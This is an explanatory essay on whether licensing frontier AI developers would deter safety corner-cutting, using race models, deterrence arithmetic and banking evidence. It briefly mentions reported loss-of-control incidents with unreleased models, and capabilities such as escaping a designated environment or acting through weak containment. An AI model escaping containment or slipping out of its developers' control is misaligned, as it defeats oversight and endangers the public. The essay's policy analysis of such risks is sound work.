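# Whether licensing deters established frontier AI firms from cutting corners on safety

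## What a licence for frontier AI developers would require

Frontier AI developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train general-purpose AI models that are among the most capable in existence. Since 2023, researchers, legislators and some of the companies have proposed that governments license this work, much as they license banks, airlines and drug manufacturers. A firm would need a licence to train or release the models that the law covers, and would keep it only while it met safety conditions. Supporters hope that the threat of losing the licence would stop firms from skimping on safety as they compete. Whether it would depends on how much a firm gains by skimping, how likely it is to be caught, whether the regulator can judge what it finds, and whether the regulator would then act against a leading company.

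### How a licence differs from other rules

Under licensing, a company must satisfy an official that it meets a standard before it may begin the licensed activity, whereas in most industries it may sell a new product until somebody shows that the product breaks a rule. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart et al., 2023), a white paper with contributors from universities, think tanks, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, describes licensing as the preventive option, in contrast to supervision that penalises a firm after the fact.

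Registration is a much lighter burden than a licence. Under the July 2026 version of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a large developer could not train or run a frontier model without a current disclosure statement on file. The statement lists the firm's names, offices, main owners and contact people. That provision does not let the official who receives the statement reject it because the firm's testing looks inadequate. A firm that failed to file would owe $10,000 a day, or $3.65 million over a year. The requirement applies only to firms that have spent at least $1 billion on AI development in the previous three years.

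Disclosure laws regulate more of a firm's conduct but still let the firm decide whether to release a model. One example is California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), in force since January 2026. Such laws typically impose a reporting duty, which is a legal duty to tell an authority about tests, risks or incidents. They may also require the developer to publish a safety framework, which sets out its rules for testing its models and for the safeguards it needs at each level of risk.

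Fines and damages awards come only after a model is in use and has caused harm. In *Licensing Frontier AI Development*, Smith (2024) attributes much of the support for licences to this delay, because some harms that people fear from advanced models are too severe to leave to the courts.

A government can also halt a particular model without a licensing system, by issuing a stop order. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) describes a House bill that would give the Department of Homeland Security this power in certain emergencies. The government has to notice the danger before it can issue a stop order, whereas a licence requires the firm to make its case first.

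### From application to revocation

A firm applies for a licence by showing how it will meet the standards. If the regulator agrees, it grants the licence subject to conditions that the firm must meet for as long as it holds the licence. Smith, a policy analyst at the RAND Corporation, expects any serious system to include conditions on security, testing and post-release monitoring. Security conditions would cover access to the model's weights (the learned numbers that make up the model), protection against insiders and the safety of the data centre. Testing would take place at regular intervals during training, again before release, and continuously afterwards. Monitoring could mean checking users' inputs and the model's outputs for dangerous behaviour that the firm's tests missed.

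The regulator then has to check whether the firm is meeting the conditions. Anderljung and colleagues list the usual powers to request information, inspect sites and require audits against a set standard, along with a duty on firms to report accidents above a certain severity. When the regulator finds a shortfall, it ordinarily gives the firm a deadline to fix it, and may also impose a fine or issue a public notice. Deadlines can be short. The July text of the FRONTIER Act, which licenses outside auditors and not developers, would give the largest developers fourteen days to explain in writing how they will carry out an auditor's recommendations.

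If correction fails, the regulator can suspend the licence or revoke it permanently. In finance, European supervisors can already revoke a bank's authorisation, and the US Securities and Exchange Commission can revoke a company's registration, which ends public trading in its shares.

Anderljung and colleagues treat denial of market access as the most severe sanction. Their example is a company that repeatedly releases models that greatly help cybercriminals, leading to billions of dollars in damage, and that has broken the mandatory standards and ignored repeated explicit instructions from the regulator. A firm that once cut a four-week test to two would have done something far less serious. Most corner-cutting would therefore draw milder sanctions, if any, and revocation would matter mainly as a threat to back them up.

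### Licensing development or licensing deployment

A government could require a licence for deployment, meaning wide release to users, or for development, which starts before the model exists. Deployment licences are more familiar. A drug company may not sell a medicine until it has been properly tested. Similarly, an AI developer could train its model freely but would have to apply for permission before launch.

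Anderljung and colleagues doubt that a licence for deployment alone would be enough for models capable of large-scale harm. Thieves can steal a model before its release, and staff can leak it. Developers also use models before release, when contract workers test them and employees run them inside the company. Some models might never go on general sale, because the firm prefers to keep them and sell the inventions they produce. A deployment licence would not cover most of this internal use. In a letter to Senate leaders in September 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation and other groups wrote that companies had not been fully transparent about loss-of-control incidents with unreleased models, and said they wanted models examined before internal as well as external deployment (ARI, 2026). The letter is advocacy and gives no details of the incidents, so it is better evidence of what critics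 want a licence to cover than of what any firm did.

A development licence would set conditions on how a firm works. Anderljung and colleagues suggest requiring firms to protect against theft, keep a register of risks and safety incidents, and assess risks before each new training run. They point to two American precedents. Builders of experimental aircraft need a special certificate even to test them. Most people who hold certain dangerous germs and toxins must register with the government, follow handling rules, undergo security assessments and admit inspectors.

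The objection to starting so early is that it gives officials a role in the research process. Rules written for one generation of models may not suit the next, and they can slow safety research as well as other work. Anderljung and colleagues acknowledge both risks. They would reserve licences for the most dangerous activities, where other approaches look inadequate, and they warned in 2023 that licensing the models available then could burden developers disproportionately to the danger.

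The two kinds can also be combined. In Smith's example, Microsoft would hold a licence for the data centre, and OpenAI would apply for a second licence to train a model there and a third to offer the finished model to customers. He also describes a system with only a deployment licence, whose conditions cover how safely the firm trained the model. This could deter carelessness, since a firm would know from the first day of training that carelessness could prevent the launch. But the regulator would check only after the firm had spent the money and built the model, by which time someone might already have stolen a copy.

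### One worked-out scheme

*A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, by ControlAI, a group that campaigns against the development of superintelligence, proposes an independent US agency with commissioners from both parties. The agency would collect fees from the firms it oversees and issue three kinds of licence.

| Licence | Who would need it | What the holder must do |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Developers of models that take more than 10^25 operations to train | Submit detailed plans for reducing risk, including ways to shut the system down |
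| Compute | Cloud providers and data centres that can run more than 10^17 operations a second | Track their hardware and check who their customers are |
| Application | Developers who build products on a licensed model | Declare the purpose and sector, and keep any modified model within the safety rules |

An operation here is a single step of arithmetic, and the total number of operations is a rough measure of a training run's size. ControlAI's thresholds are low enough that the agency would monitor data centres far too slow to produce a leading model in any reasonable time. A data centre at the minimum speed for a compute licence would need 10^8 seconds, a little over three years, to complete a training run at the minimum size for a training licence. The training threshold is also a tenth of the one in the later July text of the FRONTIER Act, which starts at 10^26 operations.

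ControlAI's proposal would have the regulator ban some capabilities outright, including the ability to escape a designated environment and the ability to improve other AI systems, even in models below the thresholds. An expert board could order the shutdown of a dangerous model. The proposal contains no scale of fines and no procedure for suspending or revoking a licence. It also states no consequence for a developer that skips a required test on a model that later proves harmless, although a licensing system has to deter exactly this conduct to stop firms from cutting corners.

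### Support in 2023 and the law in December 2026

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, once supported licensing. On 16 May 2023 he told a Senate subcommittee that a new agency should license AI work above a certain level of capability and be able to revoke licences. Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley included a licensing system in their framework for AI legislation the same year. Altman's testimony does not show how OpenAI would behave under a licence. A leading firm may want licensing because it fears the technology, but it may also benefit, because regulation can strengthen established companies, as Anderljung and colleagues warn.

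No US statute licenses frontier developers as of December 2026. A June executive order expressly rejected mandatory licensing, according to Akin Gump's *Trump Administration and House Lawmakers Launch New AI Governance Initiatives* (2026), and the California, New York and Illinois laws compared in AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) deal with transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, new to Congress in the first week of December, would create what *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) calls a full licensing regime, in which an advanced model needs approval before release. On that description, each model would need its own licence, so a refusal would block one launch without ending the developer's right to operate. Two rival House measures, the SAFE AI Act and a revised FRONTIER Act, would let the government block dangerous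 models without requiring developers to hold a licence. Because no American developer has yet held or lost such a licence, the evidence on how they would respond is indirect, and comes from their voluntary promises, the disclosure laws, government interventions against particular models, and other licensed industries.

### What counts as cutting corners

To cut corners is to skip, shorten or weaken a safety measure in order to save time or money. The term needs a stated standard to measure against, because a developer could always have tested more. That standard may be a licence condition, a statute or the firm's own safety framework. In frontier AI the practice can take these observable forms:

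- The firm shortens its tests, giving evaluators days where its rules or its past practice allowed weeks.
- Reports go missing or appear late. One example is the system card, the document a developer publishes with a model to describe its capabilities, tests and safeguards.
- The firm loosens a threshold. A model reaches the level of risk that should trigger stronger safeguards, and the firm redraws the level.
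- The model goes on sale before the safeguards that the rules call for are ready.
- Staff test a dangerous model in weak containment, for instance on a system with an open internet connection through which it could affect the outside world.

Anyone can notice a missing system card or compare two versions of a published framework, but only insiders know how long a test ran or how strong a containment system is, unless the firm has to report these details or an auditor discloses them. Some cases will also be arguable, since a shorter test may be a better one and a firm may have good scientific reasons to move a threshold. Under a licence, the regulator would decide these cases. A developer that writes its own framework can weaken the text and then comply with it in full, but it could not alter a licence condition without the regulator's consent.

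### Why established firms are a special case

Many licensing systems devote much of their effort to people who never apply, such as unlicensed drivers or back-street clinics, but this is a minor problem with the leading AI companies. Smith notes that training a frontier model takes large clusters, typically with thousands of advanced chips, and that many developers rent them from Microsoft, Google or Amazon. The July text of the FRONTIER Act applies its strictest duties only to firms with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. A company of that size has investors, landlords and paying customers, and could not train and sell a model without the regulator's knowledge.

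Cost is not a convincing excuse either. Anderljung and colleagues worry about the expense of compliance for small and new developers, and suggest subsidies for them. But a testing team's salaries and an auditor's fee are small for a firm that spends billions of dollars a year on AI. Delay is a larger burden, and it affects well-funded companies as much as poor ones, because a competitor may release first during an extra month of tests.

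An established firm would therefore almost certainly apply for a licence, and it could afford to meet the conditions. It could not hide its existence, though it could still hide particular conduct, such as an abandoned test or a badly isolated experiment. It is unclear whether the risk of losing the licence would persuade its managers to take an extra month for safety work when a rival was close behind.

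## Why competing labs cut corners on safety

A frontier developer, or lab, that spends an extra month on tests bears the full loss from the delay, while its rivals share the benefit of a lower risk of disaster. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies wrote that every company and country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), warned in *We Must Pace the Frontier* of a race to the bottom spurred by commercial incentives. Such statements can be self-serving, and Karpf (2026) observed in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei called for a slower one. But the pressure follows from fairly modest assumptions, whatever motives people have for complaining about it.

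### A race between two labs

Suppose two labs compete for a prize worth 100, such as the leading position in a market. If they move at the same pace, each has a 50% chance of winning. A lab that cuts corners while its rival works safely moves faster and wins 80% of the time. Each lab that cuts corners also adds an independent 10% chance of an accident that destroys the prize for both. The table gives a lab's expected winnings.

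| | Rival works safely | Rival cuts corners |
|---|---|---|
| Lab works safely | 50 | 18 |
| Lab cuts corners | 72 | 40.5 |

If only one lab cuts corners, it has an 80% chance of winning a prize worth 100, and the prize has a 90% chance of surviving, so the lab's expected value is 72. Its careful rival has a 20% chance of winning, for an expected value of 18. If both labs cut corners, the prize's chance of surviving falls to 81% (0.9 × 0.9) and each lab has an equal chance of winning it, so each has an expected value of 40.5.

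Cutting corners raises a lab's expected payoff by 22 if its rival works safely and by 22.5 if its rival also cuts corners. Both labs therefore cut corners and expect 40.5 each, although they could have had 50 each if both worked safely. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, a label that Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) applied to the AI companies. A promise to work safely does not help, because either lab would gain by breaking it.

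An expected penalty above 22.5 for cutting corners makes safe work the better choice for each lab, whatever its rival does. With a penalty of 25, cutting corners is worth 47 against a safe rival and 15.5 against a reckless one, while safe work is worth 50 and 18. The expected penalty depends on the chance of detection as well as the size of the sanction. Both labs also end up 9.5 better off than in the unregulated race, so a lab might sincerely ask for a rule that it would not follow alone. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) reach a similar conclusion in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, using a fuller model in which firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Bueno de Mesquita says in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that firms may support regulation because common constraints reduce the pressure to sacrifice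 safety.

The dilemma arises only if the accident risk is fairly low. If each cutter's risk exceeds 37.5%, a lone cutter expects less than 50, so a lab with a safe rival should stay safe. Up to 60%, however, a lab should still cut corners if it expects its rival to do so. Between those two figures, whether labs work safely depends on whether they trust each other to do the same. Above 60%, neither cuts corners. An August 2026 essay, *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, rejects the usual label and lets readers enter their own estimates of the chance of doom.

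The economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, find the same three ranges of risk when firms can change speed at any time. In their model, safety knowledge advances at a fixed rate, and once the leading firm's technology gets ahead of it, a disaster may permanently end both firms' profits. At low risk the firms race, at high risk they hold back, and in between they may do either. A regulator's task would be easier in the middle range, where it would mainly have to assure each lab that the other was complying. But the firms in the model hold back only to protect their own profits, so they would not be restrained by the risk of an accident that hurt the public but left the labs in business.

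Speed and safety also conflict less in practice than in the two-lab game. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that safety spending is hard to separate from spending on product quality, so fierce competition should lead to considerable investment in preventing many types of accident. A lab whose model kept deleting customers' files would lose those customers even without a regulator. The paper also argues that frontier companies neglect research into rare catastrophes. The game therefore fits testing for rare, severe dangers much better than it fits work on everyday reliability.

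### More rivals and better information

The best-known formal model of an AI race, *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), predates the current industry. In it, several teams try to build the first true AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between zero and a maximum µ, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with a probability equal to its safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster.

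A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 minus its "enmity" towards that rival. At an enmity of 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. If no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, each chooses a safety level of µ divided by the product of the enmity and the number of teams, up to a maximum of 1. Five teams are more reckless than two because a team suffers from its own carelessness only if it wins, and one of five equal teams wins only a fifth of the time.

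When µ is 2, capability can raise a team's score by up to twice as much as dropping every precaution would. With µ at 2 and enmity at 1, their formulas give the following chances of disaster.

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| No team's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Its own capability only | 33% | 67% |
| Every team's capability | 42% | 67% |

Adding teams can make the race safer when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters much more than risk-taking. Only weak teams take risks in that case, and a weak team is less likely to win against more competitors.

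The surprising result is that a race is more dangerous when capabilities are public. The leading team then takes only as much care as its lead over the second team allows, so it takes little care in a close race. A team that knows nothing about capabilities cannot adjust its precautions in this way. Fudenberg and Koh find the opposite, which supports the disclosures that a licence would require. In their model, a firm that can hide its progress for a while can build a larger lead before its rival reacts, which makes mutual restraint harder to sustain.

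The disagreement comes from timing. Armstrong and colleagues let each team choose its safety level only once, so no team can respond to another's restraint. In the newer model, firms watch each other and adjust. Frontier labs are closer to the second case because they release one AI model after another. A regulator could also collect test results in confidence to learn what it needs without telling each lab how close its rivals are.

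Later work mostly agrees with earlier work about the effect of the number of competitors. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that when a fixed pool of resources is split among more firms, the firms devote more of it to speed. Beyond a critical number of competitors, firms keep racing even though reaching artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across a wide range of tasks) has a negative expected value for them. A catastrophe would hurt them whether or not they took part, so they may as well try to win. A licence that was hard to obtain might therefore reduce racing by limiting the number of firms. It would also protect existing labs from new competitors, but those labs would still race one another.

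*Racing to the Precipice* assumes a single finish line and one winner, but AI companies can lose the lead and regain it, and they earn money even in second place. It also assumes that only the winner can cause a disaster, but a lab that is behind can have an accident with an unreleased model or have its weights stolen.

### How people behaved in a simulated race

Managers may not make decisions as these models assume. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports an experiment in which pairs of participants, each representing a company, raced against each other for money. The researchers recruited 471 people through Prolific, an online platform for research volunteers, and analysed the choices of 338. In every round, each player chose either Safe development, which moved them one step forward, or Unsafe development,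 which moved them one and a half steps and earned them more money right away. After the fifth round, each round had a 20% chance of being the last.

The player with more steps at the end won 100 units, worth £2. A winner who had chosen Unsafe risked a setback that wiped out all their earnings from the race. The risk was proportional to the share of their choices that were Unsafe, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group.

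Raising the maximum from 60% to 90% made no difference, contrary to the researchers' preregistered prediction. Participants chose Unsafe 56% of the time in both groups. The rate was 64% in the 10% group, which the researchers added later. Participants' general appetite for risk, measured by a separate gambling task, did not predict their choices.

The experiment's design penalised a small amount of corner-cutting only lightly in every group, so the results do not show that heavier sanctions fail to deter. In a nine-round race against someone who always chooses Safe, a single Unsafe choice is enough to win the whole prize. A player who made one could expect about 109 units with the 10% maximum, 103 with the 60% maximum and 99 with the 90% maximum, compared with 59 for staying safe throughout. Regulators could make the same mistake by setting penalties that grow in proportion to the offence,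 if a very small lead is enough to win the market.

The strongest predictor of an Unsafe choice was the rival's previous move. The odds that a participant would choose Unsafe were roughly 1.8 to 2.4 times as high after the rival had done so, depending on the statistical model. This suggests that one lab's visible breach could lead other labs to commit their own, and that a regulator should deal with the first breach quickly.

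Evidence for the effect in the paper's title is weaker. When both players had just chosen Safe, a participant's odds of choosing Unsafe were about a third higher for each extra step behind. That result was barely statistically significant, and it was not significant when the researchers left the participant's first-round choice out of the analysis. Among participants who had just chosen Unsafe, the estimates show the opposite pattern, with those further ahead more likely to choose it again. The researchers had not planned these analyses before collecting the data, and they caution against treating the associations as causal.

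The experiment also differs from the industry in its stakes and structure. The volunteers played for £2 and did not answer to a board or to safety staff who might resign. A setback in the game hurt only the player who took the risk, while a serious AI accident could also harm the rival and the public. Two players who both chose Unsafe earned more per round than two who both chose Safe, which made mutual restraint less attractive than in the two-lab game.

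### Safety spending without a limit on speed

A licence condition could force every lab to spend more on safety and still leave them racing. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, estimates how much such spending would achieve. In the model, three labs divide their computing power between capability research, safety research and serving customers. The model runs from the first AI that automates machine-learning engineering to the first that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab picks a constant share for capability research. Arriving earlier improves a lab's chance of a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any lab wipes out the final payoff of all three.

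Gan asks how much safer one more month of delay must make the world before a lab will accept it. Three labs deciding together would accept the delay if it cut the cumulative hazard (the danger added up over the whole period) by 0.25%, because the payoff loses that much value by arriving a month later. A racing lab needs a cut of about 8.3%. It counts only a third of the hazard that its own speed creates, which triples the required cut to 0.75%. The chance of taking the prize from a rival adds another 7.5 percentage points.

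These figures come from a scenario, not from measurements of any company. Gan takes four inputs from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In that example, three companies working at full speed take 18 months and run a 75% risk of catastrophe. The risk falls to about 40% if outside assessors estimate each company's risk and the government caps it. Gan assumes that the prize makes up half of the industry's final value, and sets the advantage of a head start so that racing labs devote 50% of their computing power to capability research. The model is therefore built to produce a race, and it adds an estimate of how different policies would change the outcome.

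| | 5% of computing power on safety | 25% on safety |
|---|---|---|
| Capability research when labs race | 50% | 75% |
| Risk of catastrophe when labs race | 75.0% | 53.6% |
| Risk under one common research share | 5.8% | 4.1% |

Gan assumes diminishing returns, so five times as much safety computing makes safety knowledge accumulate only 1.6 times as fast. Interpolating from his other results suggests that the risk would fall to roughly 46% if the labs kept capability research at 50%. But a safer technology also makes speed less dangerous, so each lab moves more computing power into capability research. This shortens the period from 18 months to about 16, and the risk ends up at 53.6%.

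Time accounts for most of the remaining difference from 4.1%. The common rule, which chooses the research share that maximises the labs' joint payoff, slows progress enough for safety research to catch up. With the original 5% safety share, the period lasts 69 months. Even a rule that delayed arrival by no more than a year would lower the risk to 47%, a larger reduction than the fivefold increase in safety computing achieves. If one lab adopted the slow pace alone, its rivals would slow down only partly, and the risk would still be 57%. A licence that imposed the same waiting period or testing schedule on every lab might therefore reduce risk more than one that set a minimum safety budget.

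The model probably overstates how far labs would speed up in response, because it places no value on customer revenue earned before the race ends. When safety takes 25% of computing power and capability research takes 75%, none is left to serve customers, whereas real labs have subscribers to keep and investors who watch sales. The common rule is extreme in the other direction, since it leaves only 0.06% of computing power for capability research, and few legislators would write that into a licence.

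The gain from the common rule also depends on the starting risk. When Gan lowers that risk from 75% to 25%, the rule reduces it to 3.8%, a much smaller gain. If the starting risk is below about 12%, the model cannot reproduce the assumed research share. The model also holds each lab's research share constant, so no lab can slow down when the danger becomes obvious or speed up when a rival falls behind.

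### Rivals outside the licence

Suppose instead that only one of the two labs needs a licence, and that the other, perhaps a foreign lab or a domestic one below the licensing threshold, cuts corners freely. With an expected penalty of 25, the licensed lab gets 18 by obeying and 15.5 by cutting corners, so it still obeys, though it could expect 50 when both labs worked safely. An exemption would let it cut corners without the penalty and raise its winnings from 18 to 40.5. Its managers would therefore have good reason to lobby for one, even if they would never break the law.

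The foreign-rival objection is most convincing in this form. In an interview with ChinaTalk, a newsletter about China and technology, Amodei called it "absolutely correct" that China would jump ahead if the United States slowed itself down. A government that agreed might grant the exemption. If it refuses, the accident risk stays at 10%, but the outsider wins 80% of accident-free races. If it grants the exemption, the risk rises to 19%, and the home lab wins half of accident-free races.

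The better choice depends on how much the government dislikes losing, which Armstrong and colleagues call enmity. If the government values a home victory at 100 and an accident at 0, it does better to grant the exemption when it values the outsider's victory at less than about 71. That threshold would fall to about 33 if each lab that cut corners had a 30% chance of an accident. The case for an exemption is therefore strong only if officials greatly fear the rival or think accidents unlikely. They may also misjudge the balance, and *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials could come to tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if falling behind seemed unacceptable.

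One reply is that the leading American labs are far enough ahead to accept some delay. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* starts from a tenfold American advantage in computing power and estimates that concrete safety demands would affect the race by perhaps 1–2%. Anthropic also describes the democracies' lead in computing power as substantial. With a lead so large that the outsider wins only 30% of the time even when it cuts corners, the licensed lab can expect a payoff of 63 by obeying. This reply works for tests that take weeks and cost little. It is much weaker if a licence holds back a finished model for a year or if a rival is nearly level.

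Another reply is that the rival has its own reasons to slow down. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that racing is in no actor's interest, including the likely winner's. In the two-player model of *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), self-interest can lead rival states to a moratorium on superintelligence, though the paper predicts that additional states would make this less likely. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), by contrast, finds that the risk of a catastrophe that would strike everyone does not affect each racer's decision. These papers disagree about what states would choose, and a domestic licence cannot bind foreign labs. A foreign government would have to impose comparable limits on its own labs and let others check them.

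If a government requires a licence for every model sold in the country, wherever it was trained, a foreign lab that cuts corners loses access to that market. The licensed lab would then face unequal competition only for customers abroad and for uses that don't involve a sale, such as a foreign state's own military work.

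## When a penalty outweighs the gain from cutting corners

In the two-lab race, each lab worked safely once it expected cutting corners to cost it more than 22.5 on a prize of 100. A regulator can influence that expected cost only indirectly, by setting fines, employing inspectors and deciding whether to revoke licences, because each firm judges for itself how likely punishment is. The usual way of combining these factors comes from *Crime and Punishment* (1974), an essay by the economist Becker that first appeared in 1968. It assumes that people commit an offence when they expect to gain more from it than from other uses of their time and resources. On this view, offenders have the same basic motives as everyone else but face different benefits and costs.

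### The deterrence condition

Suppose that a frontier developer gains an amount G by cutting a corner. With probability p, the regulator detects the breach and can prove it. The firm then pays a fine F, and with probability q it also loses its licence, which is worth V. The expected penalty is p(F + qV), so the firm complies when

G < p(F + qV)

V is the profit the firm expects to make with the licence, minus what it could still make without one. The formula extends Becker's, which has a single punishment, and assumes that the firm cares only about the average outcome. It also assumes that the firm keeps G even if the regulator catches it, since a court that can confiscate money would still struggle to confiscate a lead over a rival.

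Suppose, for illustration, that G is $500 million and p is 0.5. A fine of $1 million, the most that California's SB 53 allows per violation, has an expected cost of $500,000, or a thousandth of the gain. Fines alone would have to exceed $1 billion to deter the firm. But if its licence is worth $50 billion, the firm will comply as long as it believes that it has slightly more than a 2% chance of losing the licence once a breach is proven.

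The table repeats the calculation for lower chances of detection and for a less valuable licence. The last two columns ignore fines.

| Chance of detection and proof (p) | Fine needed without revocation | q needed if V is $50 billion | q needed if V is $5 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | $1 billion | 2% | 20% |
| 10% | $5 billion | 10% | 100% |
| 5% | $10 billion | 20% | Impossible |

For a firm that cares only about its average outcome, halving the chance of detection and doubling the penalty leaves deterrence unchanged. Becker notes that the cheapest policy would therefore be to catch very few such offenders and punish them extremely heavily. The bottom row of the table shows why this fails with licences. A firm cannot lose more than its licence is worth, so a regulator with very few inspectors cannot raise the penalty enough to make up for the low chance of detection.

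How well a penalty deters also depends on attitudes to risk. In Becker's model, raising the chance of conviction deters risk-lovers more than an equal percentage increase in the punishment, while the opposite is true of people who dislike risk. Becker cites estimates for seven serious crimes in which the chance of conviction usually had the larger effect. Those crimes include burglary and car theft, so the estimates are weak evidence about company boards. Still, a lab that expects to lose the race might well prefer a gamble, and the model implies that a higher chance of conviction would then deter it more than a proportionally larger penalty.

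The formula gives revocation no advantage over a sufficiently large fine. Becker favours fines where they are practical, because the public receives what the offender pays, whereas most other punishments also hurt third parties. Revocation, for example, would cut off the lab's customers. The main practical argument for a licence is that it puts $50 billion at risk, while legislators have been willing to authorise fines of only $1 million.

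### When winning weakens the threat

The 2% figure holds only if the regulator can still revoke the licence. A firm might expect winning the race to protect it from revocation, perhaps because government departments would depend on its models. If it is sure that cutting corners will win the race, and thinks winning has a 90% chance of protecting it, then only a tenth of the licence's value is at risk. V falls to $5 billion, so q must rise to about 20%.

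A less confident firm is easier to deter. If it thinks it has a 50% chance of winning, its chance of escaping the regulator is 45%, the effective value of V is $27.5 billion, and a q of about 3.6% is enough to deter it. The threat of revocation is therefore weakest against the lab most confident of winning, which may also have the most dangerous models.

The example also assumes that the gain from cutting corners is only 1% of the licence's value. This is plausible for a shortened test that brings a launch forward by a few weeks, but much too low if the shortcut may decide who wins the market. In the two-lab race, a lab with a careful rival raised its expected winnings from 50 to 72 by cutting corners. If revocation took away only those winnings, the overall chance of losing the licence would have to exceed 31% to deter the lab. If the regulator had a 50% chance of detecting and proving the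 violation, it would need to revoke the licence in 61% of proven cases.

If the rival is also cutting corners and has no licence to lose, the shortcut raises the lab's expected winnings from 18 to 40.5. The chance of revocation would then have to exceed 56% to deter the lab, so revoking the licence after every proven breach would not be enough when half of all breaches escape detection. An established firm also has existing AI revenue to lose as well as the prize, which makes the threat stronger than in this calculation. But q is clearly 2% for routine shortcuts.

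### One drastic sanction for every breach

Even if a small chance of revocation can deter a $500 million shortcut, threatening revocation for every breach would mean that a serious breach carried no greater penalty than a minor one. Stigler (1974) explains the problem in *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws*. If the law executes people for a minor assault as well as for murder, an attacker has no legal reason to stop at the assault. Similarly, a thief who will lose a hand for taking $5 may as well take $5,000. Economists call the extra penalty for a worse offence marginal deterrence.

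Suppose a lab that breaches its licence faces an expected penalty of $1 billion, however many breaches it commits. If the lab is about to miss an important launch date and would gain $1.2 billion by shortening a test, it will shorten the test. If the test then produces an alarming result, hiding it adds nothing to the penalty, so the lab will hide it for even a small further gain. A separate penalty for concealment would give the lab a reason to report the result.

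Repeated breaches cause a similar problem. If each breach carries an independent 20% chance of revocation, the first costs the firm 20% of the licence's value on average. The fifth breach costs only about 8%, because the firm may lose its licence for one of the first four anyway. A firm with several hidden breaches therefore has less to lose from another, unless it can reduce its punishment by confessing.

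Stigler also observes that punishing the innocent encourages crime, since it reduces the benefit of obeying the law. Suppose a firm that follows every rule still has a 10% chance of a wrongful finding against it, because the licence conditions are vague or the regulator misreads a test. Complying then lowers the chance of a finding from 50% to 10% rather than to zero, and the required q in the illustrative case rises from 2% to 2.5%. If the detection rate were 15% instead of 50%, the same error would triple the required q.

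Graduated penalties can also weaken the incentive to stay well clear of a violation, as may have happened with banks after the 2008 financial crisis. Under the earlier rules, a bank that fell slightly below its capital requirement could lose its licence. Now a slight shortfall usually leads to limits on payments to shareholders, closer supervision or an obligation to rebuild capital. *Banks' regulatory risk tolerance* (Juselius, Ponte Marques and Tarashev, 2025) compared how far above the requirement 34 American and euro-area banks aimed to stay in 2000–2008 and in 2016–2024. The average target margin fell by about two percentage points. A shock half as large as before, relative to the usual size of shocks, would now use it up.

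Capital requirements rose over the same period, which made a safety margin more expensive to keep, and the banks with the steepest rises tended to cut their margins most. Milder penalties may therefore explain only part of the change. The banks also ended up with more capital overall, despite their smaller margins. An AI regulator that adopted milder penalties for small breaches should still expect firms to work closer to the limit, and could set a stricter limit to compensate.

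### Whether a valuable licence makes its holder careful

According to the formula, a firm with a more valuable licence should take fewer risks with it. Economists have studied this idea in banking, where they call it the charter-value or franchise-value hypothesis. A bank's charter is its licence, and the charter's value is the future profit the bank would lose if it failed. The ECB (2025) still notes that banks with a valuable base of cheap, stable deposits may take fewer risks in order to protect it.

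Deposit insurance encourages a bank to gamble, because the insurer bears much of the loss. American deposit insurance nevertheless worked well for most of fifty years before running into major problems in the early 1980s. Keeley (1990), in *Deposit Insurance, Risk, and Market Power in Banking*, used the hypothesis to explain this change, arguing that valuable charters had restrained banks until competition made the charters less valuable, after which banks held less capital and riskier assets. The study covered 85 large bank holding companies from 1970 to 1986 and found that risk rose as charter values fell.

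Later tests give much less consistent results. Furlong and Kwan (2005), in *Market-to-Book, Charter Value, and Bank Risk-Taking*, studied American banks from 1986 to 2003. Charter value restrained risk in the earlier years, when it was low on average, but the effect weakened as charter values rose. They suggest that higher capital and pressure from investors had partly replaced charter value as a restraint. *Charter value and bank stability before and after the global financial crisis* finds that very large banks in OECD countries took more risk before the crisis if they had higher charter values. This was mostly true of fast-growing banks, and the relationship reversed during and after the crisis.

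*Bank Risk-Taking and Bank Rents* (De Nicolò, 2025), a study of American bank holding companies from 1995 to 2023, is the most direct challenge to the hypothesis that a valuable franchise discourages risk. Companies with higher franchise values had less capital and a higher risk of insolvency, so De Nicolò rejects the hypothesis for this sample. The incentive may still exist, because in the paper's theoretical models a valuable franchise does discourage risk, but other forces can outweigh it.

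Part of the disagreement comes from how researchers measure charter value. They often use Tobin's Q, which compares a firm's market value with the value of its assets. Jones, Miller and Yeager (2011) argue that Q is a poor guide to charter value because it rose in the 1990s while, in their view, charter values fell. They believe this fall contributed to the risk-taking behind the subprime crisis. De Nicolò also finds that government guarantees raise franchise value. A bank that is valuable because investors expect a rescue has little reason to fear failure, just as an AI lab that expects government protection has little reason to fear losing its license.

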